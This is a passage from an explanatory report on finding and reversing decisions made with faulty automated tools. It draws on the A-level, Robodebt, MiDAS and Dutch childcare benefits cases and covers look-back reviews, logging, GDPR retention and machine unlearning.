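The questions are useful because a hospital can answer most of them from its own files. There is weaker evidence that all six kinds occur. One of Frimpong's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". He acknowledges that no independent account shows how it affected Amazon's later hiring. The case therefore makes lasting effects plausible but doesn't document any. His other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, has a long public record.

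Frimpong also proposes a withdrawal protocol with steps numbered from 0 to 12:

- Steps 0 to 2: record why the organisation is withdrawing the tool and who authorised it, preserve its outputs and logs, and document what it was meant to do and what people used it for.
- Step 3: review incidents and near misses.
- Steps 4 to 7: check the data, the workflow, staff skills, and effects on trust and fairness.
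- Steps 8 to 10: give affected people a way to challenge past decisions, name an officer responsible for the remaining risk, and carry out the repairs.
- Steps 11 and 12: tell the public what went wrong and what has changed, then archive the lessons for future purchases and audits.

The protocol is an untested proposal, and Frimpong doubts that organisations would adopt it voluntarily. Following it produces evidence that others could use against the organisation, a risk that competitors avoid by keeping quiet. He expects it to work only if regulators or large customers require it and the law partly protects organisations that report their failures honestly. Without that protection, he argues, the organisations that adopt it may be those with the least to hide.

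Redress comes only at step 8, after several assessments that could take months, and it depends on people challenging decisions they may not know a tool influenced. An organisation would do better to start looking for affected people as soon as it has preserved the logs.

### Four large reversals

Four public cases show why some corrections take days and others more than a decade. Only the Dutch system included a model that learned from data. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the A-level formula was a statistical adjustment. Correcting an AI tool's decisions poses much the same problem, because in each case somebody had to find and reverse many computer-assisted decisions.

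| | Affected | How officials found the cases | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-levels, England | About 281,000 lowered grades | Compared two grades already on file | Corrected in August 2020 |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | Used debt records, then asked people to register for compensation | Individual payments due to start in mid-2028 |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 people | Reviewed past fraud findings | Class action settled in 2022 |
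| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 43,000 recognised parents | Asked parents to apply | Target of end-2027 at risk |

#### A-level grades

Students in England received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. Research Professional News reported that the formula had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2%. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) gives a total of about 718,000 entries, so the formula lowered about 281,000 grades. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, argues that adjusting for a school's history of generous or strict marking was reasonable, but that forcing individual grades to follow the school's past results so closely was unfair. A brilliant student could miss the top grade because nobody at her school had earned it before.

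Four days later, Ofqual (2020), the exams regulator, announced that students would receive their teachers' grades, or the formula's grade where it was higher. Schools had the revised results by 19 August. The correction was fast because a replacement for every grade was already on file. Exam boards could find the affected students by comparing the two sets of grades, and nobody had to apply.

The replacement grades may have been too high. The formula had lowered nearly twenty times as many grades as it raised, which suggests that teachers had been generous, and Ofqual had warned that unadjusted grades would undermine confidence in the results. A corrected grade also could not by itself restore a university place that had gone to someone else.

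#### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to claim that people on benefits had under-reported their earnings. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those with no earnings, and the government could demand the benefits back. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government collected the money partly through debt collectors and deductions from tax refunds, according to the settlement notice from Services Australia (2025), the agency that pays benefits.

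The agency paid most refunds in late 2020, as it explains in *Robodebt class action settlement*. It could do this in bulk, without working out what each person had earned, because averaging alone never proved a debt. Compensation for the harm has taken far longer. The first payments, about A$112 million in September 2022, were calculated much like interest on the money people had repaid. After a royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million.

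According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, eligible people who registered can choose a fixed payment, expected between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments expected to start in mid-2028. Administration may cost up to A$60 million more. Compensation can normally count as income and reduce a person's benefits, so the government also has to change the law to prevent this. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* describes the changes. Some of the harm cannot be repaired, as The New Daily (2026) reports that people went without food and that some took their own lives.

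#### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used MiDAS, its unemployment insurance system, to automatically accuse people of fraud when their information did not match their employers'. The state then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Officials later reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review brought the number of people wrongly accused to about 40,000.

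The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Officials had to review findings one at a time because some of the accusations were true. This was slower than replacing a grade, but the state started with its own list of everyone it had accused.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The model treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Officials could then reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry's figure of about 26,000 wrongly accused families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Authorities removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases, and the government resigned in January 2021.

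About 69,000 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. By February 2026 officials had assessed them all and recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement. Each victim gets back the money wrongly collected and receives at least €30,000 in total. About 7,400 parents were still contesting their assessment. Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld* puts the average payment at €40,400 and the total budget at €11.7 billion.

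Parents who lost a home or a job can claim additional compensation, and these claims are now the slowest part of the process. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 parents had claimed by March 2026 and 3,300 had received compensation. About 9,000 were waiting for a commission to assess their actual losses, which would have taken another 15 years at about 50 cases a month. The government therefore offered them two routes based on standard amounts. A foundation running one of these routes handles about 300 cases a month but needs to reach 675 to make every offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

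Officials may also have compensated the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the assessments, reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received victim status. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the finance ministry did not explicitly deny this but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. The ministry does not plan to ask for the money back. If the figure is right, these payments came to at least €600 million. Internal sources also said the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

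One family received about €690,000 in compensation after officials assumed that the tax authority had stopped the mother's benefit without warning. The authority's register of outgoing letters showed that it had repeatedly asked for evidence between 2007 and 2009, but government auditors did not check the register until 2025, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and expects to appeal. The family's case predates the risk model by several years, so the compensation scheme covers more than the algorithm's mistakes.

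#### What made the difference

An organisation can correct decisions in bulk when it already has a replacement for each one, as with the A-level grades, or when the faulty output was the only basis for them, as with the Robodebt debts. Otherwise, somebody has to review each case. Compensation for lost homes, jobs or health takes longest because the organisation has to establish what each person lost and why. Standard amounts are faster, but they overpay some people and underpay others. Australia lets people choose between a quick fixed sum and a slower individual assessment, which seems a reasonable compromise.

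### How to review past decisions

A look-back is a systematic review of the decisions a faulty tool may have affected. It has six steps:

1. Fix the period and version at fault. The fault may have begun long before anyone complained, so reviewers should look for the first wrong output. If the date is uncertain, they should start with the longer period and narrow it later.
2. Find the affected cases from the logs. Waiting for people to apply misses those who never knew about the tool and attracts some whom it didn't affect.
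3. Rank the cases by severity and by whether the organisation can still reverse the harm.
4. Review each case without the old score. The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and should use the evidence available at the time. A reviewer who sees the score first may simply follow it again.
5. Notify people. The letter should explain what went wrong, what the reviewer concluded, what the organisation will do and how to challenge the result.
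6. Correct the records, and send the correction to everyone who received the old result, such as an insurer or a debt collector.

If a decision was based only on the faulty output, the organisation can skip the fourth step and reverse the decision immediately. It should also stop any ongoing harm during the review, for example by telling debt collectors to stop.

### Illustration: patients whom a triage tool ranked too low

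In this invented example, an emergency department uses a tool that scores arriving patients from 0 to 100. Anyone above 60 sees a doctor within 15 minutes, and everyone else waits. On 14 April a nurse reports that a badly breathless patient scored 20, and the hospital pauses the tool. Engineers find that the tool has treated missing oxygen readings as normal since an update on 3 March.

The tool scored 9,000 patients in those six weeks. According to the logs, 1,200 of them had no oxygen reading at the time and scored 60 or below. Engineers run these patients' records through a corrected version, using the first oxygen reading staff took later, and 150 patients now score above 60.

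The corrected version could also miss people, for instance if staff gave a patient oxygen before taking the reading. A doctor therefore checks a random 100 of the other 1,050 patients. Even if she finds none whom the tool ranked too low, it could still have done so for up to about 3% of the 1,050 (at 95% confidence), or about 30 patients. The hospital may decide to check all 1,050.

It then puts the 150 patients in order:

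| Patients | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Went home, with no later visit on record | 18 | Phone the same day and offer an examination |
| Still receiving treatment | 27 | Tell the treating doctor within 24 hours |
| Died | 4 | Contact the family and start a full investigation |
| Recovered after a delay | 101 | Review within a month |

The hospital should phone the 18 patients at home before it begins the detailed review. The deaths are the most serious cases, but a call might still prevent harm to these patients.

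For that review, two doctors independently judge how soon each patient should have seen a doctor. They use what staff recorded on arrival and do not see the score or what happened later, because knowing that a patient died can make the danger look more obvious than it was. They should give measurements more weight than the summary by the triage nurse, who may have seen the score before writing it. At 20 minutes per case, the two doctors need 100 hours in total.

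Suppose they conclude that 90 of the 150 should have had faster care. A second review of the full records, including outcomes, finds that the delay probably harmed 12 of the 90. The hospital tells all 90 about the error and offers the 12 further treatment and information about compensation. It should also write to any of the remaining 60 whom it has already phoned, so that they aren't left worrying.

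Finally, the hospital marks the score as unreliable in all 1,200 records. It should not delete the score, because a later investigator may need to know what staff saw. Anyone who used the score for another purpose, such as a bed forecast, needs the correction too.

### What the logs must contain

The hospital could do this only because its logs recorded which inputs were missing. For each score, a log needs to contain:

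- the patient, the visit and the time
- the inputs as the tool received them, with any gaps
- the model version, alert threshold and data mapping
- the score and what the screen displayed
- what the user did, and the final decision.

The log has to include the inputs the tool received, because staff add late results and correct mistakes, so the current record may show an oxygen reading that the tool never received. The log also has to include every score, not just those that triggered a warning. A log of warnings alone would have left out all 150 patients, since the tool gave none of them a score above 60.

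*Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) recommends append-only logs, in which people can add entries but not change existing ones. It also recommends a model registry and data lineage, a record of where each dataset came from and what the organisation did with it. The hospital could use this record to find out whether the 1,200 wrong scores had entered another model's training data. Porter and colleagues say that most health systems lack good tools for tracking data lineage, even in ordinary data analysis.

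Institutions must also keep the logs long enough to correct past decisions. The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act would be just long enough for the triage example if the hospital acted promptly. It would be far too short for an error like Robodebt, where new evidence led to further compensation more than a decade after the scheme began.

### Logs and the duty to delete data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and Article 17 gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. Exceptions include legal claims and records that other laws require, so a hospital can usually defend keeping logs for a stated purpose. Keeping every score forever in case somebody needs it would be much harder to justify.

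A deployer can reduce the conflict by basing the retention period on how long errors take to surface and how long people have to appeal. It can also replace names with codes and store the key separately, although coded records still count as personal data as long as someone can link them to a person. As soon as anyone suspects a fault, the deployer should suspend routine deletion for the period concerned. If a patient asks for erasure during a look-back, staff should explain that the log may be her only proof that the tool affected her care.

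### Machine unlearning and its limits

Deleting a record does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular data. Porter and colleagues argue that high-risk clinical AI should have this ability built in, for cases such as when a patient withdraws consent, a data licence expires or training labels turn out to be wrong.

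Four approaches can remove or reduce the influence of unwanted data on a trained model. Retraining from scratch without the data gives the strongest assurance but can take days or weeks for a large model. Approximate methods estimate the data's influence and adjust the model to reduce it, often within hours, but some influence may remain. Certified methods put a mathematical limit on what remains, though they work mainly for simpler models. Partitioned training divides the data into parts and trains a separate component on each, so engineers can retrain only the components that used the unwanted data.

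Partitioning the data saves little work if the faulty records are spread across the parts. If engineers divided the data at random into ten parts, 20 faulty records would affect about nine of them on average. The 1,200 triage records would almost certainly affect all ten. If engineers divided the data by month instead, a fault from 3 March to 14 April would affect only two parts.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge the model should keep. Porter and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that unlearns melanoma cases from one group and then performs worse for patients with similar skin. Unlearning can remove too little as well. In a study of prostate scans that they cite, the model kept much of its performance on the data it was meant to forget after simple attempts at unlearning, while full retraining reduced that performance substantially. The hospital therefore has to test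 the changed model as it would any other update, including for accuracy in particular groups of patients.

When a model has been trained on wrong labels, correcting the labels and retraining is often better than unlearning. Suppose the hospital trained a new model to predict urgency and used the old tool's categories as the correct answers. Unlearning the 150 patients' records would remove the wrong labels, but also the examples of breathless patients without an oxygen reading, which are the most important for training the model. Replacing the labels with the reviewers' judgements and retraining would keep those examples.

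The law is also unsettled. Porter and colleagues say no court has tested whether the GDPR's right to erasure extends to a trained model. European data-protection authorities want to assess case by case whether a model still involves processing personal data. Porter and colleagues think approximate unlearning methods may be inadequate when a patient has withdrawn consent, and the hospital might then have to retrain or retire the model. Their article is an expert argument, and they report few deployed examples of unlearning, the clearest being in image generators and medical imaging research.

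A hospital that uses a supplier's model usually cannot change the model itself and may have to rely on the supplier's assurance that the data has been removed. The contract should require evidence, such as test results from before and after the change. Systems that look up patient documents when they answer a question, instead of learning from them in training, are easier to correct because the hospital can delete or amend the documents. But copies may remain in stored prompts and search logs, and the hospital has to correct those separately.
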